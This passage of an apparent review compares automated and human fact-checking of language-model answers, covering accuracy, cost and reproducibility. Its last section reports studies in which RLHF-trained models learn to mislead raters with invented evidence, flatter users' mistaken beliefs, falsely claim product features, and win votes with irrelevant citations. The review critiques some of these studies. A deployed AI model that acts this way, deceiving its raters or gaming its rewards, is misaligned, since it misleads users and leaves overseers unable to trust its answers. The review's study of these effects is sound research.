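| Accepting every claim | about 61% | 0% | 100% |

A checker that accepted every claim would beat all three snippet-based checkers, including FIRE, a 2025 program that keeps searching until it is confident. SAFE's main fault on general questions was passing unsupported claims, but here it rejects most of the true ones. Huang and colleagues argue that a single sentence rarely confirms a research claim, so a checker given only snippets finds no support and labels the claim "unsupported".

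The scoring rule probably explains some of this too. The older checkers split each sentence into claims and failed the sentence if any claim failed. If a checker wrongly rejects 15% of true claims, a sentence with five true claims passes only 44% of the time (0.85 to the fifth power). A checker that is fairly good on single claims would then reject more than half of the correct sentences, much as SAFE did.

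GPT-Researcher, a research report-writing program that the team adapted for checking, has the opposite weakness. It reads more, but it accepts pages as evidence when they are only on the same topic.

DeepFact-Eval first reads the whole report to work out what the sentence it is checking means. It sends up to five search queries, summarises the documents it finds, then asks specific questions about details in each document that the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more. It still misses small details. For example, it accepted a sentence that listed the Natural Questions test set among sets of "multi-hop" questions, which each need several pieces of evidence. The rest of the sentence was right, but researchers generally treat Natural Questions as a single-step set.

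### Doctors and fact-checkers on 834 passages

Medicine is a harder test of expertise, since doctors use experience as well as published sources. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (September 2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Eight medical professionals, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers read them first. They rarely found the same errors. Of 1,741 passages that contained claims and had at least two readers, only six had an error marked by all their readers.

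GPT-5 then judged the same passages, under a prompt that described errors as fairly rare and told it to be very confident before reporting one. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 passages to adjudication:

- 402 on which the readers had disagreed
- 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged
- 35 in which a model had followed instructions to insert an error and nobody had found it
- 8 that readers had flagged and GPT-5 had not

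Two groups of adjudicators recruited through Prolific each judged all 834 passages. One was 21 general practitioners whose professional certificates Prolific had reviewed. The other was 156 people who had passed Prolific's fact-checking test, and they had to look for a source. The doctors found an error in 692 passages and the fact-checkers in 596.

There is no separate count of upheld flags for the 389 passages that only GPT-5 flagged, but the published totals set a minimum. GPT-5 flagged 592 passages in total, and the doctors rejected about 62 of those flags. Even if all 62 were among the 389, the doctors upheld at least about 327 of them (84%). The fact-checkers rejected about 78 of the 592 flags, so they upheld at least about 311 of the 389 (80%).

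The doctors' figure may be too high. They judged each passage from memory, read the comments from GPT-5 or the earlier readers, and then judged it again on the assumption that the comments were correct. An error found at either step counted. The doctors had found errors in 65% of judgements before reading any comments, and the comments added another 20 points. Some of these changes were clearly right. For example, one doctor had accepted a statement that both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis cause greasy stools, but changed the verdict after reading GPT-5's objection that ulcerative colitis usually doesn't. But a wrong comment would have been just as likely to change a verdict if it was convincing. The fact-checkers also saw the comments but had to check them against a source, so their figure of 80% is safer.

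Medical training didn't help the first readers find errors. The medical professionals found 12% of the errors identified in the doctors' adjudications, the students 22% and the AI researchers 37%. The three groups read different passages, so the ranking is uncertain. The students and researchers also had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they knew. Looking things up probably matters more than knowing the field, at least for errors of this kind.

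The adjudicators also disagreed a good deal. Two doctors who judged the same passage agreed 81% of the time, but because they nearly always answered "error", Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05. One chatbot wrote that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. A fact-checker found nothing about this on major clinics' pages and called it a fabrication, while a doctor called it a possible complication for some people.

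### Specialists agree least about errors

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found the same weakness. It had 25 clinicians compare 13,290 statements about hospital patients with the patients' records, with three clinicians judging each statement. Agreement was highest, at 88.5%, on short claims from summaries written by a language model. On statements that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", it fell to about a third, which is the level that results when one clinician objects and the other two don't, because only one of the three possible pairs agrees.

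Their program matched the clinicians' final labels on up to 92.7% of statements, and Chung and colleagues suggest that it exceeds the average clinician. But the 92.7% measures agreement with the final labels, while the clinicians' 88.5% measures agreement between pairs of clinicians. When three clinicians split two to one, only one pair in three agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. With two possible verdicts, 88.5% pairwise agreement means that the average clinician matches the majority about 94% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated because each clinician's own vote helped to form the majority, so the program and the average clinician look about equal.

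Experts also disagreed in studies of medical papers. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, gave five clinical experts the same ten trial abstracts for each claim from a health forum. Their kappa was 0.12 on what the evidence showed and −0.18 on their own clinical opinion. These kappas are very rough, because that round covered only five claims and in 20 of the 25 judgements the experts said that none of the abstracts was relevant. The reasons for disagreeing are more informative. One patient wrote that herbs are proven to help with "regulating the cycle", which some experts took to mean easing menstrual symptoms and others took to mean skipping periods. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research, experts who checked facts against a paper's title and abstract reached kappas between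 0.36 and 0.43.

### Do labels revised by programs favour programs?

If experts miss errors that programs find, it makes sense to let programs propose corrections. But, as with medical tests, a standard that includes a program's own results tends to favour that program.

DeepFact-Bench is open to this objection. Two versions of DeepFact-Eval, which later scored 83.4% and 87.2%, were used to challenge the labels in rounds 2 and 3, but SAFE and VeriScore were not. In the last round, specialists reviewed 182 of the 621 claims again because the GPT-5 version disagreed with the labels. If those were all its disagreements, its score against the earlier labels could have been as low as 71%. It rose to 87.2% because specialists accepted many of its proposals. A good share of those proposals must have been right, since accuracy on the known answers rose in the same round, but nobody can tell which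 ones were right on the other claims.

Cecil and Freedman measured this advantage by running GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt and scoring the new runs against the same labels.

| | Flags that were right | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 run that supplied passages for adjudication | 90% | 71% |
| Fresh GPT-5 runs (median) | 82% | 67% |
| Fresh runs of Gemini 3.5 Flash (median) | 83% | 59% |

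These figures use the doctors' verdicts. The original run gained about eight points on the first measure and four on the second from being included in the adjudication. The fresh runs may have been better than their scores, since nobody adjudicated their new flags and some probably marked real errors.

An advantage of that size wouldn't reverse the main result on DeepFact-Bench, where DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 leads GPT-Researcher by 14 points. No other checker beat it on the 143 known answers, whose verdicts were fixed before any program proposed anything. The four-point gap between DeepFact-Eval's two versions is less certain, because the GPT-5 version was the last to influence the labels.

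Excluding programs creates a larger bias in the other direction. When Cecil and Freedman used only the passages on which all first readers agreed, just 2% of GPT-5's flags counted as correct. A developer who relied on those labels would have rejected a useful checker.

### Three older sets of labels

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on three existing test sets and examined the claims where it contradicted the published labels.

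| Test set | Claims | Disagreements | Accuracy before | Estimate after | Who re-examined the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 188 | 29 | 84.6% | 94.7% | Specialists in the closest field |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 200 | 90 | 55.0% | None given in figures | Specialists in the closest field |
| Factcheck-Bench (chatbot answers) | 200 | 36 | 82.0% | 93.0% | The paper's own authors |

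The SciFact estimate is generous to the program. In 12 of the 29 disagreements, the abstract supplied with the claim didn't justify its label, and Huang and colleagues counted all 12 in the program's favour. One of these labels accepted that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract had found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it also reported a rare mutation that seemed to double the risk. For the other 17 disagreements, specialists compared the two explanations without knowing which came from the program. They couldn't decide on seven, and preferred the program's on four of the remaining ten. The estimate applies that 40% to all 17. Counting only the four clear wins and none of the 12 would lower the estimate to 86.7%, so the true figure could lie anywhere between 86.7% and the original estimate.

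ExpertQA matters most here, because its labels came from experts judging answers to their own questions. Malaviya and colleagues checked 60 questions in each of two fields and, for most kinds of label, agreed with the experts more than 85% of the time, though they could see the experts' labels while checking. They also suspected that a short time frame made it hard to judge facts with confidence. Huang and colleagues took 100 claims that the experts had called definitely correct and 100 that they had called definitely incorrect. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from the experts' labels on 90 of the 200, slightly fewer than the 100 expected from random guessing.

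Fourteen of the 90 items were advice, such as to narrow down the question, or other text that made no factual claim. Specialists relabelled 30 of the other 76 without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the program on 28. They overturned one label that had treated as correct the claim that an in-memory database doesn't save data to disk, although many can.

If the rate of 28 out of 30 held for all 76, about 38% of the factual labels in this sample would be wrong. The full ExpertQA set surely has a lower error rate. Its experts judged more than 85% of claims correct in many fields, so "definitely incorrect" is a rare label, and mistakes make up a larger share of rare labels. The specialists who relabelled the claims could also use language models as tools, which may have made them more likely to agree with a program built on one.

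The Factcheck-Bench result is the weakest of the three. Huang and colleagues judged that 32 of the 36 disagreements probably came from faulty or ambiguous labels. Counting all 32 in the program's favor would give 98%, but 93.0% corresponds to counting only 22, and they don't explain the difference. Some reversals are also debatable. For example, the label accepted the claim that Lawson was established in 1975, which is right for the Japanese company, but the program rejected it because the brand began as an American dairy shop in 1939.

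Cecil and Freedman's doctors re-examined a fourth set, MedExpert, whose labels came from specialists in maternal and mental health. They upheld 51 of 65 errors that only GPT-5 had flagged, but just 32 of 59 errors that only the specialists had marked. Part of the gap comes from a wider definition of error, since some flags concerned matters of little medical importance, such as the use of stirrups during a test in pregnancy.

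### Final judges or auditors?

The argument for giving experts the final word is that they can make judgements that can't be looked up. A doctor may know of a complication that a clinic's web page doesn't list, and a specialist can tell whether a finding about common gene variants extends to the whole gene. Huang and colleagues' specialists also rejected most of the wrong proposals they received. However, an auditor who misses an error never gets to reconsider it if the program missed it too.

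But an expert who labels claims alone also misses errors, and nobody points them out later. On the 143 known answers, the same people were right 61% of the time as sole judges and 91% as auditors. That gap is too large for the missing control group to explain all of it. Judging a prepared case is less work than finding the evidence, and it uses the expert's time on the part that needs expertise.

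Auditing works only while experts can recognise when a program has made a bad case. The experts were misled on four of the 23 claims where they had been right and the first program wrong. Stronger programs make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may come with more convincing evidence, and the published figures on changed verdicts cover only the first round. It therefore seems worth keeping some claims with known answers to detect any decline in the experts' judgement, as well as using blind first verdicts and spot checks of undisputed claims.

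For claims like the one about spotted fever, another round of review may not produce a reliable label. It is more honest to keep both verdicts, with the reasons for each, than to take a majority vote between a doctor and a fact-checker.

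## What does each kind of checking cost, and can its verdicts be reproduced?

Checking one claim has cost from a twentieth of a cent to $7.50 in published studies. Programs are mostly at the cheap end and groups of people at the expensive end, but the ranges overlap because the price depends on how hard the claim is and how many times a person or program judges it. A low price matters less if repeating the check would reverse many of the verdicts.

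### Prices per claim and per answer

Zhao and colleagues priced three programs, including their own checker, BAFE, on biographies with about 44 claims each. The other prices in the table are for freelancers hired by Min and colleagues, a research checker built by Huang and colleagues, and annotators who judged Japanese claims for Niwa and colleagues. The per-claim figures for biographies are the price per answer divided by the number of claims.

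| Checker | Year | Task | Verdicts per claim | Price per claim | Price per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's program | 2025 | Biographies | One run | $0.0005 | $0.02 |
| BAFE | 2025 | Biographies | One run | $0.0015 | $0.07 |
| SAFE | 2025 | Biographies | One run | $0.011 | $0.49 |
| Upwork freelancers | 2023 | Biographies | One rater (two for 10%) | $0.10–0.15 | $4 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | 2026 | Research reports | One run | $0.21 | $21 per 100 sentences |
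| DeepFact-Eval | 2026 | Research reports | One run | $1.16 | $116 per 100 sentences |
| Professional annotators | 2026 | Answers about Japanese rumours | Three raters | $7.50 | About $85 |

These prices leave out the researchers' own time, and the program prices depend on how they are counted. In *PASS-FC*, Zhuang (2025) put SAFE's model fees at $2.89 for 691 claims, or 0.4 cents each, about a third of the price that Zhao and colleagues measured. Zhuang left out search fees and used claims that were already split, which probably explains much of the difference.

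### Why the gap changes size

People and programs cost money in different ways:

people's cost per claim = raters × time per verdict × hourly pay

program's cost per claim = runs × (text processed × price of the model + searches × price of a search)

Each Japanese claim cost about 65 times as much to check as a claim in the 2023 biographies. Three annotators judged each Japanese claim instead of a single annotator (a factor of 3), and each verdict took three minutes instead of about 21 seconds (a factor of 8.7). The annotation company charged about $50 an hour, while the freelancers earned around $20 (a factor of 2.5).

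Time per verdict depends on the material as well as the raters' care. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, reports an average of 165 seconds per claim. Its annotators took each claim separately, and 69% of their evidence was in table cells, whereas the freelancers could check many claims about one person against the same page.

Harder claims make programs more expensive too. DeepFact-Eval processes about 517,000 tokens for each sentence it checks. Its price of $1.16 is about 100 times what SAFE costs on a biography claim.

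The price of human work rises by a similar factor. Building DeepFact-Bench, the set of 944 research claims, took more than 400 hours of expert and in-house work, or about 25 minutes per claim. At an assumed $30 an hour, that is almost $13 per claim, about 110 times the freelancers' price. On this estimate, both easy and hard claims cost roughly ten times as much to check with people as with a program.

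However, an elaborate program costs more than freelancers when the claims are easy. DeepFact-Eval would cost about ten times as much as the freelancers on biographies. Zhuang reports that another checker, DEFAME, cost about $50 for 200 claims, or 25 cents each, also more than the freelancers charged.

Running a model many times can also reverse its price advantage over human checkers. Jain and colleagues ran their checker 50 times on each sentence. They published no price, but 50 runs of SAFE would cost about 56 cents per claim, about the same as one verdict from a crowd worker who gives 25 an hour for an assumed $15. Fifty runs of DeepFact-Eval would cost $58, more than four times the estimated cost of an expert.

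Paying for more searches or a larger model often brings little benefit. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* compared a single search per claim with an agent that chose its own searches. On 714 claims, the agent made about nine model calls per claim instead of one and was 1.5 points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-Researcher a larger search budget, its price rose from 18 to 28 cents per claim and its accuracy fell slightly. Zhuang's checker cost 25 times as much with GPT-4o as with GPT-4o mini, but its accuracy on one of the two test sets was only 72.0% instead of 70.2%.

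Grouping saves much more. DeepFact-Eval's price falls by four-fifths when it judges ten sentences together, though it loses seven points of accuracy.

### Checking 10,000 answers

A developer who wants verdicts on 10,000 answers with 35 claims each has 350,000 claims to check. ChatGPT's 2023 biographies had about 35 claims and eight sentences each, so a checker that works on whole sentences would have about 79,000 to judge.

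| Method | Money | Hours of work or running time |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's program | $170 | 90 |
| BAFE | $540 | 960 |
| SAFE | $4,000 | 3,800 |
| Freelancers, one per claim | $40,000 | 2,000 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one sentence at a time | $92,000 | Not published |
| Crowd workers, five per sentence | $235,000–456,000 | 15,700–30,400 |
| Professional annotators, three per claim | $2.6 million | 53,000 |

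The crowd workers' figures assume pay of $15 an hour and use the two speeds Jain and colleagues measured, 25 verdicts an hour in their first wave and 13 in their third. The freelancers' hours assume pay of $20 an hour. The program times assume each program does one thing at a time.

If the verdicts matter, BAFE is worth the extra few hundred dollars over the cheapest program because it came much closer to the students' verdicts.

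SAFE spends 28.7 minutes on a biography, while a freelancer spends about 12, so SAFE is faster only if many copies run at once. A hundred copies would finish in 38 hours, but finding and testing a hundred suitable freelancers could take weeks. Even a large platform can run short of raters. In their second wave, Jain and colleagues wanted 256 hours of rating for each of ten experiments. After three days they had an average of 185, because each experiment had only about 80 active raters.

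Programs can also become faster by doing more in each step. VeriScore makes about 60 model and search calls for an answer with 23 claims, which takes around 100 seconds. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) runs one search per sentence, then uses a small Llama model trained to list and judge all the claims in one pass. This was 6.6 times faster, so 10,000 such answers would take about 42 hours instead of 278.

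Experts are too slow to check 79,000 sentences. At 25 minutes per sentence, the job would take one person about 33,000 hours, or more than 16 years of full-time work. But auditing a program's objections takes an expert less time than checking from scratch. In the study by Huang and colleagues, specialists worked alone in the first round, which took 65.5% of all expert time. Judging from the published shares, the time per claim then fell to about 55% of its original level in the first audit and 30% in the next two. Part of that drop came from the specialists having seen the claims before.

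Anyone who needs only the average factual precision can pay people to check a sample of claims. With 1,000 randomly chosen, independent claims, the margin of error is about ±3 points. Three professional annotators would charge $7,500 to judge them. Claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so it is better to check a few claims from each of many answers than all the claims from a few.

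### The same evidence and a different verdict

An automated fact-checker can give different verdicts on the same evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* ran a checker built on a small open model twice on 293 claims. For 292 of them, the model received exactly the same text both times, but 32 verdicts changed (11%).

These changes barely affected the overall score. The checker was right on 151 claims in the first run and 152 in the second. Of the changed verdicts, eleven went from wrong to right, ten from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong verdict to another. Accuracy on the three separate test sets changed more, by 2 to 5 points, as large as many of the differences researchers report between checkers.

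The cause is uncertain, but it may be how the server stored and reused parts of earlier prompts. When a single loaded copy of the model handled every call, the replies matched those of the first run for 292 of the 293 claims. Two runs from the same loaded copy gave identical replies for all of the 714 further claims. A researcher with an open model can send every call to one copy, but a customer of a commercial service usually can't control which copy handles a call.

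Without that precaution, the checker's verdicts matched across repeated runs on 89% of claims. Two of the 2023 freelancers agreed on 90% of claims in biographies written by ChatGPT. The claims and verdict labels were different in the two comparisons, so the similarity of the figures is partly a coincidence, but it shows that a program's verdicts aren't automatically more repeatable than those of two people.

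### Searching again months later

An unchanged program can get different search results from one run to the next. *Automated Query Generation for Evidence Collection from Web Search Engines* (2023) describes how Bing returned different pages for the same query on different occasions. The researchers ran each query 12 times over three days and kept only the claims whose evidence page appeared in at least half of the runs.

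Over longer periods, most search results change. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild*, ran the same queries two months apart while checking political claims, and only 30% of the web addresses overlapped. Their checker's accuracy barely changed. Zhuang also reran a checker after two months, on more than 600 claims from chatbot answers, and its accuracy moved by no more than half a point.

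These results suggest that scores are reproducible, but they are weaker evidence that individual verdicts are. Half a point is a net difference of about three claims in a set of that size, and many more verdicts could have changed in both directions, as they did with the small open model. Verdicts are most likely to be stable for well-known facts, which many pages repeat. If only one local newspaper reported a fact, losing that page can turn a supported claim into an unsupported one.

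About a third of the web pages that Chen and colleagues found were also hard for a program to read because they were behind paywalls, in PDF files or protected against automatic copying.

### Claims that stop being true

A checker can also be right to change its verdict, because the facts can change. In one of Zhuang's examples, a claim made in July 2023 says that the United States has 94 operating nuclear reactors. The US government's energy statistics counted 93 in August 2023 and 94 in April 2024, so the claim was false when it was made but would pass a check in 2024.

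This problem is common in ordinary questions. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 21 of the 85 questions in the Japanese test set could change within a year. One such question is whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app. The answers to another 18 could change over a longer period.

Zhuang's checker deals with this by attaching a period to each claim. If the claim names a date, the checker uses it. It works out phrases such as "three years ago" from the date of the check, and if the claim gives no time, it uses the date of the check as the period. A claim can pass only if the evidence covers its whole period. But writing the date into the prompt isn't always enough. When Niwa and colleagues did this, it significantly changed the scores of three of the six models they tested, but not of the others.

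### When the original model is gone

A check that depends on a company's model may be impossible to repeat after the company withdraws or updates the model. FActScore's program used InstructGPT to split biographies into claims, and one version used the first LLaMA model as its judge. Lage and Ostermann (2025) report in *OpenFActScore* that the original LLaMA weights were hard to obtain by 2025. They rebuilt the program to run on any openly available model.

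Lage and Ostermann tested four models on the claims that the freelancers had labelled in 2023. Google's Gemma came closest to the human scores overall, and its factual precision was off by 1.7 to 6.3 points. Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, did much worse, giving InstructGPT's biographies 67% when the freelancers gave them 42.5%. But Olmo was good at splitting text into claims, and its training data and methods are public, so they used Olmo to split the text and Gemma to judge the claims.

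The combined program gave ten language models much lower scores than the two versions of the original 2023 program had. GPT-4's biographies got 50%, compared with 73% and 60% from the original versions. The correlation with the original scores was above 0.99. The ranking matches only one of the original versions, although Lage and Ostermann write that it stayed the same. The other version put ChatGPT slightly ahead of GPT-4, and the combined program reverses that order.

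The lower scores may come from how the text was split into claims. Gemma's scores were close to the freelancers' when it judged their corrected lists of claims, and slightly higher on ChatGPT's biographies. On Olmo's lists, ChatGPT scored only 47%. The biographies were about different people, so this isn't conclusive, but it means that scores from different versions of a program can't safely be compared. Someone who wants to rank models can replace parts of the program, as long as the same version scores all of them.

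A replacement checker can change many verdicts and still produce similar scores. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a model to imitate VeriScore. Its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.94 across models and 0.80 across single answers, but it gave the same verdict on only 66% of VeriScore's claims. It left out 15% and judged almost 18% differently.

Closer agreement is possible in some tasks. *VeriTaS* (2026), a test set for fact-checking claims with images and video, regenerated 689 claims to see how much its automatic pipeline depended on particular commercial models. The results agreed very closely with the originals.

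### People can't repeat a check exactly either

Researchers can seldom hire the same people again, and those who return no longer perform the same way. The crowd workers in the study by Jain and colleagues became more accurate between the first wave and the third. They also slowed down, which almost doubles the price of a verdict at the same hourly pay. Some groups in the third wave also had to read the checker's output, so practice may not explain all of the slowdown.

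If two teams repeated the experiment and followed the published instructions exactly, the one using newcomers would probably get figures closer to the first wave, while the one using regulars might get figures closer to the third. It would help if studies reported how many of their raters had done the task before, as well as the raters' pay and training.

### Making a check repeatable

The simplest way to make search-based verdicts easier to reproduce is to save the search results. *SciHazard* (2026), a test of whether AI models give dangerous scientific help, uses web searches to score answers. It excludes anything published after 15 April 2026 and stores each set of results with its query. Later runs reuse the stored results and search the web only when a query has no match.

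Saving search results works well for repeating the same check with the same model. It works less well with a replacement model, which will probably word its queries differently and so miss the saved results. Even with saved search results, a model may judge the same text differently on a second run.

Without a date limit, a checker can also seem to improve over the months simply because someone has published a verdict. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, accuracy was 49.0% with an open search but 33.5% when the search covered only pages from before each claim. Excluding fact-checking websites lowered it to the same level, so the open search had probably found articles that gave away the answer. However, the date limit also changes the evidence a great deal, since searches with and without it shared only about 12% of their pages.

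Human raters can record the evidence they relied on. Niwa and colleagues had each annotator note the web address, the deciding passage and the time. They published the addresses and passages but not the full pages, whose copyright belongs to others. A reader can confirm that a passage supports a claim, but if the page disappears, nobody can check whether another paragraph contradicted the claim.

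Repeated sampling reduces random variation in a model's verdicts. Suppose a checker gives the right verdict on a difficult claim in 80% of its runs. Two single runs would agree 68% of the time, while two majority votes of five runs each would agree 89% of the time. If the checker is wrong in 80% of its runs, a vote of five will be wrong 94% of the time, so voting makes verdicts more stable but not always more accurate. Five runs of SAFE on the 10,000 answers would cost about $20,000, half the freelancers' price, and fifty runs almost $200,000.

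Reference labels need the same care as checkers, especially when people keep correcting them. Huang and colleagues number each version of DeepFact-Bench, record every change, and tie every score to one version. They plan to have experts review the labels again whenever changes affect more than 5% of the verdicts. If one checker scores 83% on one version and another scores 85% on the next, they can't be ranked until both have run on the same labels.

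## What does a model learn when paid raters supply the reward?

When raters' verdicts serve as a reward, the harm depends less on how many mistakes the raters make than on whether those mistakes tend in the same direction.

### Random mistakes and consistent leanings

Developers usually fit the reward model to raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

chance that raters prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of answer 1 − reward of answer 2))

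If raters prefer the more accurate of two answers 90% of the time, the accurate answer's reward is 2.2 points higher. If they also press the wrong button one time in five, they choose the accurate answer 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The gap shrinks to about 1.0, but the accurate answer still gets the higher reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that corrects for random flips of this kind unless half the labels are flipped.

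The guide puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that error rates in public preference datasets range from minor to nearly 50%, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Mistakes that cluster on certain prompts aren't purely random, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the standard method treats disagreement as noise around one fixed preference.

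### Which of two answers earns more?

Suppose a model can answer a question in a cautious or a confident tone, making ten claims either way. Raters accept every true claim and reject the false ones they notice.

| | Cautious answer | Confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 2 | 3 |
| True factual precision | 80% | 70% |
| Score if raters catch 40% of false claims in both | 92% | 88% |
| Score if they catch 60% in the cautious answer and 20% in the confident one | 88% | 94% |

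Raters catch about two of the five false claims whether they notice errors equally often in both answers or less often in the confident one, so their overall accuracy hardly changes, but their preference reverses. If they pick the answer in which they notice fewer errors, and toss a coin for ties, the cautious answer wins 63% of comparisons in the first case and the confident answer wins 72% in the second.

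Training then exaggerates the difference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which

odds of an answer after training = odds before × e^(β × reward gap)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If the model starts out confident in 20% of its answers, the share changes like this:

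| β | Raters catch errors equally | Raters lean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 13% | 39% |
| 2 | 8% | 62% |
| 4 | 3% | 91% |

With strong training, the model gives the confident answer 91% of the time, although raters preferred it in only 72% of comparisons. Real training only approximates the formula and can't amplify a kind of answer that the model never gives.

Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on a different bias, the preference for answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The team then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, the one they kept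 agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the others. The same training method can therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending on which answers the reward favors.

### Do raters trust a confident tone?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured this leaning in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models write 1,500 texts, mostly everyday material such as news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models had hidden instructions to sound authoritative, or cautious and unsure, or to vary the complexity of their language. Crowd workers from Prolific marked the errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 texts themselves. The table shows the share of texts with a factual error, excluding refusals.

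| Tone | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in twice as many authoritative texts as cautious ones, but the crowd workers found errors in less than a third as many authoritative texts as cautious ones. This reversal is stronger than the one in the invented example. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, which probably explains part of the real difference in errors.

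The researchers' percentages match counts of only 6 in 48, 12 in 59 and 14 in 57, so the doubling could be partly luck. The researchers also don't regard their own labels as strictly unbiased. The crowd workers' figures come from many more texts, and it is hard to explain why the workers would find fewer errors in confident writing unless the tone affected them.

The workers also had little time. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and the median worker made over £13 an hour, which left less than three minutes to check both texts for seven kinds of error.

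Overall ratings give even less weight to factual accuracy. In an experiment with 900 texts, one group of crowd workers marked errors and another rated quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In the experiment on tone, quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive a text seemed, though this may be partly because good answers sound more assertive.

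Hosking and colleagues found weak evidence that RLHF makes models sound more assertive. At the same quality rating, Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model trained on preference scores by a different method. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain the difference in assertiveness.

### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

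In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with RLHF and then tested people on the models' outputs. In one task, a small Llama model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In another, a small coding model wrote programs.

The researchers rewarded the question-answering model in two ways. One reward model imitated people who had judged arguments without a time limit, and the other imitated votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

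Thirty-five Upwork freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. None of the raters knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | All wrong verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitating judges of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
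| Questions, imitating Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the training, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first row, the freelancers did worse than chance after the training. They used the full three minutes both times, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained model had gotten better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. In one case, statistics about national economies convinced a freelancer that open-access publishing brings publishers more money.

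The experiment has a serious flaw, though. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that the reward models never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only the first 482 tokens, out of about 5,000 on average. According to GPT-4o, that wasn't enough to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The model usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't check its answers against the passage, so training could only teach it to sound right.

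Their full account on ICLR Blogposts describes a new run of the Chatbot Arena version. They gave the whole passage to both the model and its judge, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with people or re-run the other two versions. The programming task had a milder form of the same problem.

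The original figures therefore probably overstate what ordinary training does, but they are still informative about judges who can't check what they read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often. Raters as hurried as Chiang and Lee's freelancers may be more like the judge without the passage than the judge with it.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied small Llama models trained to satisfy customers immediately in a simulated shop, which deliberately showed customers only a product's price. When the newer model had no information about whether a product had the desired feature, it claimed that the feature was present in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When the model's information showed that the feature was missing, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Nobody in this experiment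 checked facts, so it doesn't measure how well raters check.

### Citations that nobody opens

Long factual answers now often come with links, which give raters another shortcut. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared answers by two search-augmented models. Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations.

The team then used a language model to classify the citations in about 800 conversations as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. In a statistical model of the votes, supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. If those votes were used as a reward, a model would be rewarded almost as much for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one.

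These are correlations, and an answer with many irrelevant links may have other qualities that people like. The voters were also users rather than paid raters. Three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, so people often disagree about what makes a good answer.

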